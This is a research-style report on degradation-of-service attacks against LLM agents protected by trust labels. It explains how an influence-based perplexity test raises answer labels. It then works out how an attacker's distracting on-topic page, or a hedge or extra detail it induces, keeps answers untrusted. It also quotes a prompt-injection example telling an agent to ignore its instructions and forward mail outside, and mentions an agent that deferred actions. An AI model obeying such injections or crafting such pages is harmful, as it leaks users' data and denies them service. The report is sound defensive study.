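# Denial of Service by Distracting Content: How Attackers Make Defended Language-Model Systems Less Useful Without Breaching Them

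## Background: untrusted text, trust labels and availability

Denial of service by distracting content is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by predicting how a given text continues. The attacker puts plausible, on-topic but unreliable material where the software will pick it up. A defence inside the software then marks the answer as untrusted, and the software is not allowed to pass an untrusted answer to any step that requires trusted data. This makes the answer less useful, even though the attacker steals nothing and takes control of nothing. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) presented a defence that uses such marks in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. In a single sentence among its limitations, they call the attack a "degradation of service attack", or degradation attack for short.

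### How a model comes to read text from strangers

An LLM by itself has only its training and the user's question to draw on, so developers connect it to other sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. In an agent, the model can also request tools, such as a web search, a mailbox lookup or a bank transfer. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, fetches documents if it has a store of them, and may reason about a plan. It then names a tool and its arguments, the tool runs, and the result is added to the agent's working text before the next round.

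The software builds that working text by turning the whole conversation, including tool results, into a single prompt, which it feeds to the model at every round (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Strangers may have written much of it, since anyone can publish a web page and anyone who knows an address can send an email.

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, written to make the model do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails contains a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address, which would leak the user's mail if the agent obeyed.

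The attacker reaches the model only through content that the model reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this "indirect prompt injection" and listed ways to deliver it: web pages that a search will return, emails, code in public repositories, and snippets that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chat. They also found that Bing Chat, when reading the page open in the user's browser, followed instructions on the page that the user could not see.

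An ordinary program has separate channels for commands and data, but an LLM works directly on text and lacks "a formal way to distinguish instructions from data" (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but the model still processes everything as one sequence, and Wang and colleagues describe injected text drawing the model's attention weights away from the developer's instructions. Training and filters make a successful injection less likely but can't rule it out, so Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, class them as probabilistic defences and look for stronger protection.

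### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally concerns three properties that an attacker can damage. A system loses confidentiality when someone sees data they have no right to see. It loses integrity when someone changes its data or behaviour without the right to do so. It loses availability when its intended users can no longer get timely and reliable use of it. In the office example, the forwarded email first damages integrity, because the agent acts on a stranger's orders, and then confidentiality.

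Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same division in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy classifies attackers' goals as violations of availability, integrity or privacy.

Degradation attacks are attacks on availability, a category that includes any attack that makes a system less useful, slower or unusable without theft or takeover. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues already listed availability among the threats that text could pose to an LLM. Costa and colleagues mention a milder variant in which the attacker makes an agent take extra turns or call costly tools unnecessarily.

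Researchers have mostly studied threats other than attacks on availability. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025 and counted 30 aimed at integrity, 4 at confidentiality and 2 at availability, both of which target the model's step-by-step reasoning. None of the 41 defence papers they collected protects availability. They searched for "prompt injection attacks" and "LLM agent attacks", so they could easily have missed work on availability attacks that inject no instructions. The search terms less easily explain the lack of defences for availability. People who build protections for agents have been designing them to stop hijacking and leaks.

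### Labels and the conservative rule

One family of those protections is information-flow control. The software attaches labels to data, carries them through each computation and blocks actions that the labels forbid. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. A confidentiality label specifies "who may observe this data", and an integrity label, which this report calls a trust label, specifies "what sources influenced this data".

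Trust labels often exist already. Siddiqui and colleagues point to corporate mail servers that mark outside messages as external, office software that classifies documents, and company search engines that identify internal results. A developer might also rate the official Python documentation above a community question-and-answer site. The defence assumes that these input labels are correct and that an attacker can write anything into untrusted sources but cannot alter trusted ones.

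The simplest trust scale has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). To calculate with them, the defence needs an order and a way to combine. Kolluri and colleagues write the order as T ⊑ U, which reads "T is at most as restrictive as U". A set of labels with such an order is a lattice if any two labels have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The least upper bound is their join, written ⊔: the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. With two values there is little to work out:

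- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

When a computation produces new data z from x and y, z by default gets the join of their labels, ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), which is the strictest label among its inputs. This rule may restrict more than necessary, but it never lets untrusted material pass as trusted. *SPA* (2026), another design for agents, explains that a summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, so an attacker cannot make text trusted by having a model rephrase it.

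An LLM's attention mechanism lets every part of the input affect every word of the output, so engineers can't state exactly which inputs the model uses, as they often can for an operation in an ordinary program. Under the conservative rule, everything in the prompt therefore counts as an input.

Siddiqui and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a user who asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted source that gives approximately 8.4 million as of 2021 and an untrusted one that gives around 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million, a figure it could have taken from the trusted source alone. The conservative rule still labels the answer untrusted, because T ⊔ U = U. Ninety-nine trusted results and one untrusted result would give the same label, because a join does not depend on proportions.

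Trust labels restrict what an agent may do next. Costa and colleagues describe a policy under which an agent may take a consequential action, such as sending a message, only if the decision and the data behind it are trusted. In a basic agent, the software labels the conversation with the join of all its messages' labels, so one untrusted result early on restricts the rounds that follow.

In the literature, label creep is the spread of restrictive labels to more and more data until useful actions are blocked. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for labels that come from inputs that never flowed into the output, like the second search result above. Label creep happens even without an attacker. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documentation, and conservative restrictions can stop them from finishing tasks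 that depend on it.

### Which direction is "less restrictive"?

The word "high" confuses readers of this literature because it marks the restrictive end of the confidentiality scale but the permissive end of the integrity scale. High-confidentiality data is secret, so few people may see it, while high-integrity data is trusted, so the software may use it freely.

| Scale | Less restrictive | More restrictive | Join of the two |
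|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | trusted (high integrity) | untrusted (low integrity) | untrusted |
| Confidentiality | general (low confidentiality) | secret (high confidentiality) | secret |

Siddiqui and colleagues put the less restrictive label, which they call "more permissive", at the bottom of both scales. Label improvement means giving an output a less restrictive label than the strictest one among its inputs. Relabeling an answer from untrusted to trusted is therefore a step down in their diagram, although in everyday terms it raises the answer's trust.

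Other papers orient the scales differently. *SPA* places secret data at the top of one scale and trusted data at the top of the other, so it has to combine confidentiality labels with a join and trust labels with the opposite operation, a meet. In *APPA* (2026), where a label consists of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust, "suspicious" ranks below "trusted" and labels can only move down as an agent works. Under all of these conventions, mixing trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data.

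Software can track both confidentiality and trust, and data combined from several sources may then have a worse pair of labels than any one source had. Costa and colleagues describe a company database as confidential and trusted, and the public web as public and untrusted. An answer that draws on both is confidential and untrusted, a combination neither source had.

### Attack success and usefulness

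Evaluations of defences rely on three measures that Debenedetti and colleagues defined for AgentDojo, a widely used test environment with simulated email, chat, travel and banking tools. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack causes no harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, such as a transfer to their account. AgentDojo pairs its 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 attacked cases.

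Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks when there is no attack. A tester then adds an attack to each task, and the agent completes only 48 and makes the payment the attacker wanted in 2 runs. Benign utility is 80%, utility under attack is 48% and the attack success rate is 2%. The user has lost 32 of the 80 tasks that used to work, which is a good result for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the agent. The attack success rate leaves out this loss because it counts only the payments, so on that measure alone the defence looks close to perfect.

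Debenedetti and colleagues remark that their second metric, utility under attack, can count as a measure of robustness to denial of service. In their tests, most models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility when attacked. But those attacks were prompt injections meant to hijack the models, and the loss was a by-product. It is therefore weak evidence of how much utility an attacker could remove on purpose.

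An agent can have a low attack success rate because it does too little. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that turns text into images, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default prompt. The researchers inspected the runs and found that the agent often put off financial actions when the user had given incomplete details, so they switched to a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a standard set of injections succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a filter named PIGuard reduced that to 0.0%, but the share of tasks completed with no attack present fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

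### Noise, distracting content and instructions

An attacker who can add one page to the New York search could add irrelevant noise, such as a bread recipe. A capable model will usually answer as if the recipe were absent, although Siddiqui and colleagues concede that extra documents can sometimes lower a model's performance. The attacker could also add an instruction, such as a line telling the model to forward the user's mail, which would be a prompt injection. Distracting content is on topic, unlike the recipe, but contains no instructions. An example is a sober-looking article claiming that a recount had put the population at 7.6 million and that officials had withdrawn the older figure. The article can lead the model to give the wrong number or to hedge between two numbers.

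The article contains no commands, so a filter trained to spot them in untrusted text has nothing to detect, and training a model to disregard them does not help. Wang and colleagues tested a similar attack in which the attacker invents a fact, such as a false weather report, so that an agent told to act on the weather takes the wrong action. Two defences that stopped almost all attempts to switch the agent to a different tool did little better than no defence against this attack, because the agent was allowed to take the resulting action. Their attacker wanted a particular wrong action, which makes it an attack on integrity. An attacker who only wants the answer to stay untrusted has an easier task, because it does not matter how the model errs.

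Under the conservative rule, even the bread recipe would make the answer untrusted, because any untrusted page in the prompt does so whatever it contains. The choice of text matters only when a defence tries to undo label creep by ignoring the labels of inputs that had no influence on the answer. Such a defence can ignore the recipe's label and mark the answer trusted, but it can't ignore the label of the article about the recount if that article changed the answer.

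## How a defence raises the trust label of an answer

Siddiqui and colleagues built a defence of this kind, which they call an influence-based label propagator. The software runs around an existing model without changing it. It checks whether the less restricted documents would have been enough to produce the answer and, if so, drops the labels of the others. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) lists the approach among earlier attempts to limit how much information-flow control reduces agents' usefulness.

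The procedure has four steps.

1. The software retrieves a set of documents C (the context) for the user's prompt x, and the model writes an answer y from x and all of C.
2. The software computes the conservative label L, the join of all the labels in C. It then searches for less restrictive labels whose documents alone would still have made y a likely answer.
3. If it finds such a label L′, the model answers the prompt again and reads only the documents at or below L′.
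4. The system returns the new answer y′ with the label L′ and throws y away.

The documents that the model reads in step 3 form a subcontext, written C|L′ = {c ∈ C : ℓ(c) ⊑ L′}. If the only labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), the only subcontext worth trying is C|T, which contains the trusted documents. An unlabelled document gets the most restrictive label, so forgetting to label a document can't make an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

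The software produces an answer and a label, and another component must decide what an agent may do with them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a study of privacy leaks from agents, notes that the method computes labels but does not enforce any privacy checks.

### Testing whether the untrusted documents mattered

An LLM can compute how probable each token (a word or part of a word) in a finished answer was, given everything before it. The software can therefore take the answer y, which the model wrote after reading all the documents, and compute how probable y would have been if the model had read only the trusted ones.

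To turn these probabilities into one score, Siddiqui and colleagues use negative perplexity. For an answer of n tokens, the utility is

U(y | x, C) = −(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the i-th token of y after reading the prompt, the documents in C and the earlier tokens of y. The expression without its minus sign is the perplexity. If the model was certain of every token, each pᵢ is 1 and the perplexity is 1, its lowest possible value. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, as though the model had been tossing a coin at each step. The exponent −1/n averages over the tokens, so that long answers don't score worse merely for being long. The minus sign makes higher values better.

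The label L′ passes the test if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. Because utility is negative perplexity, the left side is simply how much the perplexity of y rises when the model loses sight of the more restricted documents. A small rise means that the remaining documents support the answer nearly as well. Siddiqui and colleagues then call L′ "λ-similar" to L.

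The test is one-sided, so if removing the untrusted documents makes y more likely, the left side is negative and the label passes at any tolerance.

### The New York example

The search for New York's population returned one trusted and one untrusted result, so the conservative label of the answer, 8.4 million, is untrusted. The only other possible label is trusted, and its subcontext contains only the trusted result.

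Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the perplexity of this answer is 1.10 when the model reads both results and 1.15 when it reads only the trusted one. Siddiqui and colleagues set λ to 0.2 in their agent experiment, and the rise of 0.05 is below that, so the trusted label would pass. The model then answers again from the trusted result alone, presumably with the same figure, and the software labels the new answer trusted. An agent may now pass it to a tool that accepts only trusted data.

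If the trusted result had listed the city's boroughs but no population figure, the model would have had to guess the figure or recall it from training, and the perplexity of the original answer might have risen to 2.60. That rise of 1.50 is far above the tolerance, so the answer would have stayed untrusted. This is correct, because the answer came from the untrusted page.

A trusted source can also raise the label of an answer from an untrusted source by repeating it. In another example from Siddiqui and colleagues, a user asks how to install a program, and the answer is a command that downloads a script and runs it with administrator rights. If only an untrusted page contains the command, the answer stays untrusted. Once an administrator in the user's IT department confirms the command, a trusted document supports the same answer, and the label improves. This is convenient, but a colleague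 who copies an unchecked command into a trusted page also makes it trusted.

### Why an error in the test cannot cause a breach

Siddiqui and colleagues concede that the influence test is a heuristic and that an attacker can mislead it. The second answer protects the system when the test gives a wrong result, which could otherwise be dangerous.

In the installation command example, suppose the first answer is 50 tokens long and contains a download address from an untrusted page, which differs by one token from the address on the trusted page. The answer's perplexity is 1.05 when the model reads all the documents. When the model reads only the trusted page, the probability of that token falls from 0.99 to 0.01, and the probabilities of the other 49 stay the same. Because perplexity averages over the whole answer, it rises only by a factor of 99^(1/50), or about 1.10, to roughly 1.15. With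 λ at 0.2, the label passes. If the software had put a trusted label on the original answer, the agent would have been allowed to run a script from the attacker's address.

Rather than relabelling that answer, the system has the model write a new one without the untrusted page, so the attacker's address cannot get into it. A prompt injection in the page cannot affect the new answer either, however easily the model would have obeyed it, because the software removes the page before the model runs. Confidentiality labels work the same way, so an answer that the model writes from general documents alone cannot reveal what the secret ones contained.

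The test can wrongly pass a label when an untrusted document did matter. The user then gets an answer written without that document, so the answer may be wrong or incomplete. The test can also reject a label when the trusted documents would have sufficed, which leaves the answer untrusted and less useful. Neither error lets untrusted text into a trusted answer.

The guarantee depends on correct input labels and concerns only where the answer came from, so a trusted page with an outdated figure will produce a trusted answer with the same error. It also covers only the text of the answer. Untrusted documents still influence the comparison that decides whether the label improves, because they help shape the original answer y and its perplexity. A degradation attack exploits this influence.

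### Scales with more than two labels

Some applications need finer labels. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of labels that combine reliability with age, where a trusted document from today has the least restrictive label and an untrusted one from last month has the most restrictive. An answer might be obtainable either from trusted documents up to a month old or from today's documents of any reliability, and neither label is less restrictive than the other. The software then returns both, and the application chooses.

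To find these labels, the algorithm searches the labels directly rather than trying every subset of the documents, because 14 documents have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets. It starts at the conservative label and tests each of the next less restrictive ones, always against the full context, so that several small losses can't add up to a large one. It continues below each label that passes and abandons the branch when a label fails. When no label below the current one passes, it adds the current one to the result.

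Abandoning a branch is safe only if utility is monotonous, which means that adding documents never makes it worse:

C ⊆ C′ implies U(y | x, C) ≤ U(y | x, C′)

Under this assumption, if a label fails, every less restrictive label below it also fails, because it would leave the model with even fewer documents. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the algorithm then finds every minimal label, meaning every passing label with no passing label below it. Without the assumption, the algorithm still terminates and returns labels that can't be ranked against one another, but it may miss better ones.

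The assumption fails for real models because irrelevant or contradictory text can distract them. Suppose the documents carry only dates. Today's document contains the answer, last week's contradicts it, and last month's explains the contradiction. When the software removes last month's document, the model has two conflicting accounts, so the answer becomes unlikely and the search stops. The software never tries today's document alone, which would have passed, so the answer keeps a more restrictive label than it needs. This failure can't occur with only two labels, because there is no label below "trusted" to overlook.

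The number of model calls depends on how many labels the documents carry. If the labels are trusted and untrusted, the defence adds about two runs to the original one, one to score y with the trusted documents and one to generate y′. In the worst case, where every document has its own label and few labels can be ranked against each other, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents. To reduce computation, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest listing the least restricted documents first in the prompt. The prompt for each smaller subcontext is then just the beginning of the full one, so the model can reuse its stored intermediate results.

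They also tried a different architecture, the k-nearest-neighbours language model, which needs only one additional call. It computes one set of token probabilities from the model without any documents and another by looking up similar passages in the documents, and takes a weighted average. Removing a document changes only the lookup, which takes little compute.

If a developer knows from the start that the next step will accept only trusted data, the system can retrieve only trusted documents and skip the search. The search is useful when nobody yet knows how the answer will be used. The answer might go into a store that serves other users, or into an email that someone later forwards to other people.

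### Results without an attacker

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, a family of open models from 2023. They had no existing test data, so they made three datasets.

The first consists of 128 short documents with the social security numbers and birth dates of invented people, and 64 questions about them. Each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, and the software had to find every minimal combination of documents that contained the answer. In one example, document A holds both facts about person 1, B and C hold one fact each about person 2, and D holds both facts about person 2. The correct combinations are ABC and AD. Both models found exactly the right combinations for 55 of the 64 questions (85.9%). The k-nearest-neighbours architecture reached 53.1% with the 7B model and 57.8% with the 70B.

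The figure was 85.9% with an extra pruning step and about 81% without it. These documents all have the same wording, so even an irrelevant record makes the format of the answer more likely and can seem influential. The researchers therefore estimated each label's average contribution (its Shapley value, a measure from game theory) and discarded combinations containing labels that contributed little.

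For the second dataset, Siddiqui and colleagues took 240 pairs of news articles on similar topics from a collection made for research on fake news. Each pair had one high-integrity and one low-integrity article. GPT-4 wrote 3,465 questions and answers about them. For 647 questions, the trusted article was enough and the label could improve. With a perfect search for articles, the 7B model improved 56.7% of these labels and the 70B model 39.3%. With a realistic search, which sometimes failed to find the relevant article, the figures were 49.8% and 39.9%. In their list of contributions, they claim an improvement in at least 50% of cases on all datasets, but on the news data only the 7B model with a perfect search achieved this.

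The method also improved labels that should have stayed untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues put the rate of these errors at about 23% for the 7B model and 19% for the 70B, with a perfect search. When a label is wrongly improved, the user receives an answer written without the untrusted article that the question needed. The 7B model assigned the correct label to 74.7% of the questions. A conservative rule that never improved any label would leave all 647 improvable answers untrusted, but it would be right about the other 2,818 questions, or 81%. The method does worse by that count, although the count treats both kinds of error alike. The researchers attribute the weaker results partly to the quality of the automatically written questions.

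The third dataset most closely resembles the work of the agents that information-flow control is meant to protect. The researchers wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant searches the web, a mailbox or a calendar and gets back results with trust labels, as in the New York example. In 20 of them the label could improve, and in the other 20 the answer needed the untrusted source. The 7B model improved 17 of the 20 labels that could improve, and wrongly improved a label in one case. The 70B model improved 19, and wrongly improved a label in two cases.

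This experiment also compared the quality of the first and second answers, measured by word overlap with a reference answer (the ROUGE-L score, which runs from 0 to 1). Where the label could improve, the second answer scored about the same as the first, with differences of 0.005 and 0.025 in its favour. Wrongly improving the label, by answering without an untrusted source that was necessary, lowered the score by 0.34 for the 7B model and 0.31 for the 70B.

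| Dataset | Measure | Influence test, 7B | Influence test, 70B | Introspection, 7B | Introspection, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | all minimal labels found | 85.9% | 85.9% | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| News pairs, perfect search | improvable labels improved | 56.7% | 39.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Agent conversations | improvable labels improved | 85% | 95% | 45% | 80% |

Siddiqui and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2025 journal version that their method gives a more permissive label than the baseline in "more than 85%" of cases. The baseline must be the conservative rule, and the cases are the 20 improvable conversations. Seventeen of 20 is exactly 85%, and with so few cases a 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. The two models' results differ by two conversations.

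The results on the first two datasets are probably somewhat optimistic for another reason. The software tested the dataset's reference answer, whereas a deployed system has only the answer its own model wrote. In the agent conversations, the researchers tried both. With reference answers, both models improved all 20 labels and made no wrong improvements, so every error with the models' own answers came from a poor first answer, written with all the documents in view, which gave the test the wrong text to compare.

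Developers also need to choose the tolerance λ carefully. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 on the synthetic and news data, and accuracy fell steeply when λ was too low or too high. The best value was markedly higher for news articles than for the synthetic records, so a value that works on one kind of text may not work on another.

On the synthetic data, model size made little difference, and Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that a small model could run the test on a large model's answers. But on the news data the larger model improved fewer labels, which makes the effect of size harder to judge. Current models are much stronger than Llama-2 and would presumably write better first answers, which should remove some of the errors in the agent conversations, though this is a guess from 20 cases. Two later papers, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and *Kairos* (a security layer for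 agents, 2026), still call tracking data through a language model an open problem. None of the three datasets included untrusted documents written to interfere with the test.

### Asking the model which documents it used

Asking the model to identify the influential documents takes less computation. Siddiqui and colleagues call this introspection and used it as their baseline, after seeing other researchers get models to cite sources for their answers.

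Introspection almost always failed on the synthetic records. After seeing one worked example, the 7B model named the right combinations for 1 of the remaining 63 questions and the 70B model for 8. The agent conversations, with two documents and two labels, were much easier. The 7B model improved 9 of the 20 improvable labels and the 70B model improved 16, three fewer than the influence test. Siddiqui and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound because introspection depends heavily on the wording of the question, and they expect it to work best with larger models.

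Newer small models are not necessarily better at judging whether an input affected an output. *Sightline* gave Qwen3-8B a prompt, one of its inputs and the resulting output, and asked whether the output reflected that input. The model answered yes for about 98% to 99% of the pairs, although 12% to 14% of the inputs were not reflected in the output. A defence that relied on those answers would hardly ever raise a trust label.

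Introspection alone offers no protection when it errs. In the agent conversations, the 70B model wrongly raised two labels. If a system had put those labels on the original answers, text that depended on an untrusted source would have passed as trusted. An attacker could also plant an instruction in a document to leave that document off the list. A developer could fix this by having the model answer again from only the permitted documents, as in step 3 above, which protects the system however the label was chosen. The choice of method then affects only how many answers become usable and how good they are.

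## How distracting content keeps the label low

The influence test starts from the model's first answer, which the model writes with every document in its context, including any that an attacker has supplied. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that when an adversary is present, their method assigns the lowest integrity label "by design", to avoid harm from prompt injection. The adversary can then add "unreliable distracting information that makes it impossible for the system to improve the label", so the rest of the software can do less with the answer.

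"By design" is a loose description, because no step of the method detects an adversary. The label stays untrusted whenever the test fails, whether the page's author was hostile or careless. "Impossible" is also stronger than the evidence supports, because the paper includes no test of the attack. Its threat model describes an attacker with a different goal, who wants untrusted data to reach a trusted output or secret data to reach a public one.

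Nobody appears to have published a direct test since. Costa and colleagues describe the method and say their framework could include it, but leave it out of their system for simplicity. The case for the attack therefore rests on the definition of the test and on experiments measuring how easily irrelevant text distracts a model.

### When an untrusted page blocks the improvement

Suppose a search returns some trusted documents and one untrusted page that the attacker wrote. The label improves if removing the page raises the perplexity of the first answer by no more than λ. If the model ignored the page, its answer is roughly what it would have written without it. The trusted documents support that answer, so the software drops the page's label, and the attack only adds some computation.

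To block the improvement, the page normally has to change the answer in a way that the trusted documents do not make likely. A page that leads the model to write "residents" instead of "people" will rarely be enough.

How much has to change depends on the length of the answer. In this example, λ is 0.2, as in the agent experiment, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose the model gives every token of its answer a probability of 0.90 when it reads all the documents and 0.88 when it reads only the trusted ones. The two perplexities are 1/0.90 ≈ 1.11 and 1/0.88 ≈ 1.14. The rise is about 0.03, which is below λ, so the label improves.

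Now let the attacker's page put one foreign token into the answer, meaning a token that only the page makes likely, such as a figure that appears nowhere else. With the page in view, the model gives this token 0.90 like the others. Without the page, it gives it 0.01. For an answer of 20 tokens, the perplexity under the trusted documents becomes

(0.88¹⁹ × 0.01)^(−1/20) ≈ 1.42

which is 0.31 above the original 1.11, and the answer stays untrusted. In an answer of 100 tokens, the other 99 dilute the same foreign token and the label still improves.

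| Tokens in the answer | Foreign tokens | Rise in perplexity | Label at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.03 | trusted |
| 20 | 1 | 0.31 | untrusted |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 | trusted |
| 100 | 3 | 0.19 | trusted |
| 100 | 4 | 0.25 | untrusted |

What matters is the share of foreign tokens, s. With these probabilities the rise is

(1/0.88) × (0.88/0.01)^s − 1/0.90

and it passes 0.2 once s exceeds about 3.2%. A single foreign token can therefore block any answer of up to 31 tokens. Short answers, such as a price, a phone number or the address that a tool needs, are the easiest to block, and they are also the kind that an agent tends to pass on to another tool.

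The attacker gains little from making the token more surprising. If its probability without the page were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the share of tokens the attacker needs would fall only to 2.1%, because the score depends on the logarithm of the probability. Loosening the tolerance to λ = 0.5 has a larger effect, raising that share to 7.8%, but it also passes more answers that really did need an untrusted document.

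In real answers, surprise is spread less evenly across tokens than this. If the attacker's page leads the model to write "7.6 million", the "7.6" is surprising without the page, but "million" is quite predictable after "7.6". An inserted sentence might contain only three or four surprising tokens, with ordinary grammar in between, so an attacker can't simply count words.

The rule that the page must change the answer has two exceptions. The first is a page that agrees with the trusted documents. If those documents support the correct answer only weakly, the answer's perplexity might be 1.35 without the page. A page that repeats the answer word for word could lower it to 1.05 when the model reads everything. The difference is 0.30, so the answer stays untrusted even though the page changed none of its words. This can't happen if the perplexity under the trusted documents is 1.2 or less, because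 perplexity is never below 1, so the difference can't exceed 0.2.

The other exception needs more than two labels. Suppose a developer ranks sources as trusted, community and untrusted. The attacker posts on a community site that New York has 7.6 million inhabitants, and an untrusted news page in the same results identifies the post as a hoax. Given all the sources, the model correctly answers 8.4 million. The search for a better label first tries the community level, which removes the news page but keeps the hoax and the trusted source. The model may then assign the correct answer a low probability. If it does, the search stops without trying the trusted source alone, and the answer keeps its untrusted label even though none of it came from the attacker.

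### Added details, hedges and spoiled answers

The page usually does change the answer, and it can do so in three ways that affect the user differently.

The page can keep the label low by supplying a detail that the model adds to its answer. The news dataset of Siddiqui and colleagues includes two articles about an Apple announcement. The trusted article reports new red iPhones, while the untrusted one describes five fruit-inspired colours, from Cherry to Grape. Asked about new iPhone colours, a model that reads both might answer "red" and then add lemon, lime, blueberry and grape. A model that read only the trusted article would be very unlikely to add those colours. The detail here is false, but a true one would also keep the label low if no trusted document contained it. A stronger model offers no obvious protection, because a good answer usually includes relevant details.

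A page can also contradict the trusted source and make the model hedge. If the trusted source gives New York's population as 8.4 million and the article about a recount gives 7.6 million, a careful model may report both figures and say that the sources disagree. Nothing in the trusted source alone would lead the model to mention a disagreement or the lower figure, so the hedge adds several foreign tokens to the answer. The answer then loses its trusted label, even though many users would want an assistant to report the conflict.

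Finally, the page can confuse the model so that its first answer is wrong, garbled or irrelevant. The software then correctly finds that the trusted documents do not support that answer. The documents may still contain everything the user needs, but the software checks only whether they support what the model wrote.

The agent conversations provide some evidence for this last route. The two models together missed four improvable labels, and all four improved once the researchers replaced the models' first answers with correct ones. Siddiqui and colleagues add that in almost all the errors they saw, the model could not answer the question with all the documents in view.

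These failures happened with no attacker and at most two search results per conversation, which suggests a hostile page could cause more of them. But four cases from old models are weak evidence. The substitution also can't show how often each route would occur under attack, because a correct reference answer also lacks stray details and hedges.

The harm to the user depends on how the distracting content keeps the label low. If it only leads to an added detail or a hedge, the answer may still be good to read, and the user loses something only when an agent tries to act on it. But if it spoils the first answer, the user gets a bad answer as well as a low label.

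### How easily text distracts current models

Research on distraction has mostly measured whether a model still answers correctly, which is close to what the attacker needs but not the same. An accurate answer with an extra detail counts as correct in these experiments but could fail the influence test, so accuracy probably understates how often a page affects an answer.

The kind of text makes a large difference. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes a now-standard division of the text in a model's prompt into golden text, which contains the answer, and counterfactual, related, irrelevant and random text. The bread recipe in the New York example is irrelevant text. The kind of distracting content that Siddiqui and colleagues describe would mostly be related or counterfactual.

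Truly irrelevant material no longer reduces models' accuracy much on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

Average accuracy barely changed because large drops on some questions were offset by gains on others. On the tenth of GPQA questions with the largest drops, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 12.2 points and Mistral Large 3's fell by 53.2. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the models answered without reasoning first.

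An attacker would find such noise hard to use, because they could not tell in advance whether a page of gibberish would hurt the answer to a particular question, help it or do nothing. The noise hurt largely different questions for each model, and the correlation between models averaged zero on two of the benchmarks.

Tests with logic puzzles provide similar evidence. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models a four-step deduction with irrelevant rules mixed in. Most models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, made no errors with 128, but DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64. However, the irrelevant rules did not contradict the relevant ones, so the models never had to choose between competing claims.

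Text written to resemble the question is much more harmful than random text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets. They added either a random document, an unrelated chat history or a "hard negative", a passage that another model wrote for that question but that doesn't help answer it. A random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9.0%, and a hard negative lowered it by 38.3%. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the losses were 15.1% and 30.3%.

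The averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst results, so the scores on single datasets are easier to interpret. Three of the datasets test question answering over retrieved documents, the setting closest to a degradation attack.

| Model and dataset | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
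| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Musique | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SealQA | 60.4 | 53.4 | 37.6 |

Gemini lost more than half its score on two datasets and almost nothing on the third, where gpt-oss-120b had its largest drop, so a single figure for how distractible models are would not mean much. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better. The comparison between random and on-topic text is more useful. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted distractors by similarity to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer.

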